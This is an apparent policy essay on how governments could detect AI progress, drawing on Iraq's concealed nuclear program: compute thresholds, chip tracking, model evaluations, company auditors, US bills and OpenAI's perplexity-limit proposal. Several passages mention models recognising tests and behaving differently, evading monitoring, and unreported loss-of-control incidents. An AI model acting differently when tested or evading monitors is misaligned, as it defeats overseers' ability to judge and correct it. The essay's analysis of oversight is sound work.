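Researchers have to train models to find out whether a new method works, so governments that restrict or monitor chips may also slow or observe algorithmic progress. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tests how far this is true. He listed 36 pretraining improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, then estimated from the original papers how much computation and hardware the experiments took.

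Among improvements that took more than negligible computation, the number of operations used to develop a new method grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, and the capacity of the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.14. Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, the median new method will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that scale, chip controls might begin to hold back research.

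But the starting point was very low. The 2017 experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, or 1/250,000 of the European threshold. A quarter of the 36 improvements took negligible computation, often because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and needed only brief tests. Some of these still needed many chips at once. The experiments for ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among many processors, used about 600 times the hardware capacity of the transformer experiments.

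Barnett then estimated that researchers could have made about half of the improvements even if nobody had been allowed to use more total computation than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or more hardware than eight H100 chips. He concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His figures leave out some of the compute that the research required. Published papers describe the experiments that worked but rarely the failures before them. They also tend to omit the later, larger tests of whether a method still works in a big model, and the study could not cover private work at closed companies. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would have used it more carefully, so some methods might have been possible with less than their inventors used. DeepSeek's stock of chips suggests that the uncounted compute can be large for a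 company that wants to stay close to the leading developers.

AI systems are now doing part of this research, which may change how much compute limits it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that additional research labour has already about doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of compute for experiments. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims of a compute bottleneck. A bottleneck could still appear later, when AI systems produce ideas faster than anyone can test them, and some methods may work only in very large models. In either case research would again depend on large data centres, where governments could observe it if they tracked a company's total use of chips as well as its largest training runs.

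## How far the comparison between Iraq and AI holds

Writers on AI governance already borrow from nuclear controls. Ansari describes Haydn Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ansari himself argues that monitoring hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as IAEA verification is, rather than to make it impossible. Iraq belonged to the nuclear regime and deceived it for a decade, so its case is relevant to anyone who plans to copy that regime.

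### Compute is more like uranium than like centrifuges

In both cases, officials tracked something they could measure because they could not measure the capability itself. Analysts in 1990 followed rotor machines and special steel, and regulators in 2026 count the operations in a training run. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were assuming larger pretraining runs were the way to get better models just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference.

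Calutrons have no rotors, so even perfect knowledge of Iraq's rotor machines would have revealed nothing about Tarmiya. The comparison with AI is limited because every known way of improving a leading AI model uses chips. Developers need them for reinforcement learning, long reasoning and experiments with new methods, and distillation needs a stronger model that someone trained on chips. Chips therefore resemble uranium, which every enrichment route requires, while a threshold on one model's training compute resembles a rule about centrifuges. A government that knew how many chips each developer had, and how heavily it used them, would have a weakened but useful indicator for nearly every route to a better model.

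Iraq also held hundreds of tonnes of uranium that it had not reported, which shows that a common input can go unaccounted for. Barnett sees a similar danger in smuggled chips, which leave no formal records, and in governments that stockpile chips before a ban. Infrared imaging can find an undeclared data centre by its heat, according to Ansari, but analysts cannot tell AI training from climate simulation from power use alone, which is much the same problem they faced with Tarmiya's transformers. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this kind of detection.

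Caputo's warning fitted 2024 and 2025 well. In early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss began the steep fall that Cotra and Denain measured. A regulator who had concluded in 2025 that pretraining no longer mattered would have stopped monitoring it at the wrong time. An intelligence agency would have made the same mistake if it had moved all its analysts from centrifuges to calutrons.

### Whether controls push developers onto other routes

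A compute threshold gives developers some reason to find gains that do not count towards it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari cites four techniques that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a highly capable model below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of compute at inference.

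That list shows that avoidance is possible, but not that anyone has chosen a method to escape the law. The expense of compute gives developers a stronger motive to save it. The duties above today's thresholds are mostly assessments and reports, which cost little compared with a leading training run. In Iraq, too, export controls probably reinforced a preference that scientists had formed for other reasons.

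A cap would give companies a much stronger incentive to use methods the rule does not cover than a reporting duty would, because a company that reached the cap could advance only by those methods.

### Following the leaders

Enrichment specialists in the 1980s judged methods by what the industry used. AI specialists also look to the leading companies, but with better reason. Those companies have the most chips and do much of the research, so the next jump in the best models will probably come from one of them. Iraq needed only to repeat what the United States had done in 1945 and wasn't trying to advance the state of the art.

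The AI counterpart of Iraq is therefore a developer who trails the leaders and wants one dangerous capability that already exists. Such a developer can ignore general performance, accept a clumsy method and copy from a stronger model. Someone who knows only how the leaders train their models may overlook these options.

Calutrons were also old and well documented, so a careful analyst could have put them on a list of enrichment methods to look for. An AI regulator can likewise list reinforcement learning, distillation and longer reasoning, and should look for signs of each. But an algorithmic advance may be new to everyone, in which case it could not have been on any list.

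The effects of an AI advance are also hard to forecast. A physicist can calculate how much uranium a calutron beam will carry before anyone builds the machine. AI researchers can forecast a model's loss but not what the model will be able to do at that loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

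### Products and secrets

The largest difference between the cases is that AI companies sell what they make. Foreign analysts could not buy uranium from Tarmiya, whereas anyone could test DeepSeek's R1 after its release, regardless of what DeepSeek had disclosed about its chips.

But a release reveals a capability only when the company chooses. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tracked its pretraining loss privately since at least 2019, seven years before it published the curve. The curve includes an internal model with a lower loss than any model OpenAI had released. The advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations complained in a letter to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They wrote that neither the public nor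 lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". The signatories were campaigning for regulation and "any" is too strong, but OpenAI's curve supports their point about unreleased models.

Some of the most important facts concern how people inside a company work, and customers cannot observe them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

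Keeping a secret is different from lying to an inspector. Iraq broke a legal duty it had accepted to declare its nuclear material. An AI company that keeps a training method to itself is usually protecting a trade secret, and in most places no inspector has the right to ask about it, so outsiders can infer little from its silence. Kay observed that an Iraqi refusal to open a building at Tuwaitha would have been informative in itself. Outsiders could learn from an AI company's refusal only if they had a right of access.

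A secret government AI program would resemble Iraq's much more closely, because it would have no customers. Barnett thinks states unwilling to admit inspectors to military data centres may also keep them out of classified AI research. He suggests recruitment as one possible sign of such a program, since few people can advance the leading models and others in the field might notice if a government hired several of them. This sign would lose its value if AI systems took over the research.

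### Testing finished models

A swipe sample can reveal enrichment whether the uranium came from a centrifuge or a calutron. The closest thing in AI is a test of the finished model. Evaluators give it difficult tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and can score the results without knowing how the developer trained it.

Two groups have already detected faster AI progress without needing access to developers' training records, while the causes were still uncertain. Epoch AI's index showed the acceleration of April 2024. METR's separate measure, based on the length of tasks a model can complete, began rising 40 percent faster in October of that year.

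The match breaks down in several places:

- **Access.** Inspectors have to reach the right building before they can take a swipe, and evaluators have to reach the right model. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders cannot test it without permission.
- **Behaviour under test.** A uranium particle cannot react to the laboratory. A model may recognise a test and behave differently. Pachocki expects such awareness to increase, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.
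- **Effort.** A poor score may mean only that the evaluators used the model badly. Ansari notes that a modest model can become a powerful agent once someone connects it to tools and a lasting memory.
- **A line to measure against.** Highly enriched uranium has an agreed definition, but governments have no agreed score at which a model becomes dangerous.

Models that a company uses internally matter most here, because they could speed up its own research long before it sells them. Ansari reports that the EU AI Act applies to these models, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out how to enforce the Act's duties while the models are in use.

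### Whistleblowers and evaluators inside companies

The young engineer who fled Iraq in 1991 told American officials which enrichment method to look for, and this helped them understand photographs that had meant little to them before. An employee of an AI company could similarly tell officials what to look for if the company had a new training method or an unreleased model. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, included protections for such whistleblowers. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the draft would also have required outside audits and overridden some state AI laws.

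An AI employee who speaks out risks a career, whereas the Iraqi engineer's relatives were killed, so companies should find it harder than Iraq did to keep everyone silent. But the law has to protect more than reports of illegal conduct. An employee who sees a sudden jump in capability may have nothing illegal to report, because discovering a better method breaks no law.

Employees can also be wrong about matters outside their own work. The engineer was right about the calutrons, but the claim attributed to him that Iraq had made 40 kilograms of HEU was far off. Someone who works on one stage of training could similarly misjudge the whole model. Anyone who receives such a report should test the model before drawing conclusions about its abilities.

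Evaluators inside AI companies resemble the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq, but those inspectors had much more access after the 1991 war than before it. Before 1991, they saw what their hosts at Tuwaitha had prepared. After the war, they could act on intelligence and arrive unannounced. An evaluator who sees only the models a company chooses to present is in the same position as the inspectors before 1991.

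American arrangements in late 2026 are closer to that earlier position. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, according to the Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

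Auditors hired by a company may still find a great deal, because they can talk to staff, read training records and test a model before release. IAEA inspectors at Tuwaitha could not have had comparable access. But the company can limit what its auditors see or publish, and the accord provides no auditors for companies outside it.

### The American bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give outsiders firmer rights. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

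| Bill | Who tests | Main control | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, with tests before internal or external use | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release | The approval step comes at release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

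The SAFE AI Act comes closest to detecting powerful models whatever route developers take, because its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. Under MONITOR, a company could in principle use a powerful model in its own research for months before seeking approval to release it.

SAFE would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to stay within limits on the growth of capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Limits on inputs would have the same weakness as compute thresholds if officials chose the wrong input. Limiting capabilities instead would cover every route to them, but officials could enforce those limits only as well as evaluators could measure capabilities.

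The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a serious delay. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, OpenAI's log-perplexity would fall by 0.156 × 1.5 = 0.23 in that time, about as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 (0.99) and the point at which OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems (about 0.76). The rate may not last, but the delay is long by any recent measure of progress. The draft also has only one Republican backer, and none of the three bills is law.

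### The dispute over perplexity

In late November, shortly before the SAFE and MONITOR texts appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a measure that developers could adopt themselves. He regards progress in predicting text as the key to advancing AI generally. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is having a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

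Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it reflects any improvement made in pretraining. A larger run, better text and a better model design all lower it, so a regulator would not need to know which of these a developer had used.

It has no such independence afterwards. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, sets them out:

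1. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's capability index gives them 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 first although o3 is more capable.
2. A company could change its training in ways that made the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost.
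3. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of behaviour that people did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

An extreme example shows that perplexity can be gamed. Log-perplexity is an average of −ln p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick at once, but they might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick at all.

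Averages per token are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln p of 1,040. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its average is 0.80. If the other splits it into 1,700, its average is 0.61, and it appears to have passed Pachocki's next window when the first company has not. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts, which would also stop each company from measuring on its own code.

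A measurement on public models suggests how much a perplexity limit would leave uncovered. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, corrected for the way each divides text, and fitted an equation of the form

score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 6.9 points a year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the progress (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent) would have continued with perplexity held fixed. If this result also holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

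Even that may be optimistic, because companies under a limit would move people and chips to the remaining routes. Ivanov's sample also contains only reasoning models, so it excludes the switch to reasoning itself, such as the jump from GPT-4o to o1.

The two chief scientists disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki named progress outside pretraining as one of four difficulties with his own proposal, and he wrote of "other measurements" from the start. Kaplan would still measure loss, but he would also measure the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, he also raised the idea of embedding evaluators in companies, while OpenAI's essays named no outside verifier.

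A perplexity limit alone would shift regulators' attention from the size of pretraining to its quality. Reinforcement learning would go unwatched, as calutrons once did, although everyone knows about it. Kaplan's additions would largely correct this, because two of them measure what the finished model can do. Larsen and colleagues still favour even the simple limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, since companies could extend a standard once they had one. They worry more about methods that companies would discover but not use while the limit held, because a thief or a company that broke the agreement could then apply them all at once.

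### Missed jumps and false alarms

Anyone relying on OpenAI's curve as their only indicator would have missed the rapid gains of 2023 to 2025. Its steep fall in 2026, which the capability indices have not matched, may be an early warning of abilities that tests have not yet measured, or a false alarm.

Adding more indicators reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. Suppose evaluators test 200 models a year and two have an unexpected dangerous ability. If the test detects nine out of ten dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it produces on average 1.8 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones, so about 15 percent of the alarms are correct. These numbers are invented, but any search for something rare has the same difficulty.

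How strong an alarm has to be depends on what officials will do about it. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of missing a dangerous model and F the cost of acting against a safe one, then action makes sense when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose M is 100. A second test that costs 1 is worthwhile if the probability is at least 1 percent. Blocking a model for a year, at a cost of 50, is worthwhile only if the probability is at least 33 percent. An alarm that indicates a 15 percent probability therefore justifies more testing but not a ban. In 2002, American agencies had broadly similar weak evidence, and governments used it to support a war.

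Missing a dangerous AI model can have very serious consequences, because a release may be impossible to reverse. Barnett notes that the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and that nobody can verify the deletion of every copy. Iraq's magnets, by contrast, weighed more than 50 tons each, and inspectors could still find them in the desert. This favours sensitive tests before release, followed by a quick, inexpensive second check of the models they flag.

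If the second check is as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 77 percent of the models that fail both will be dangerous. Two tests of the same kind are hard to make independent, because a model that can detect one test may also detect the other. An employee's account or the company's training records would be a better second check, because the model's behaviour during the test cannot affect them.
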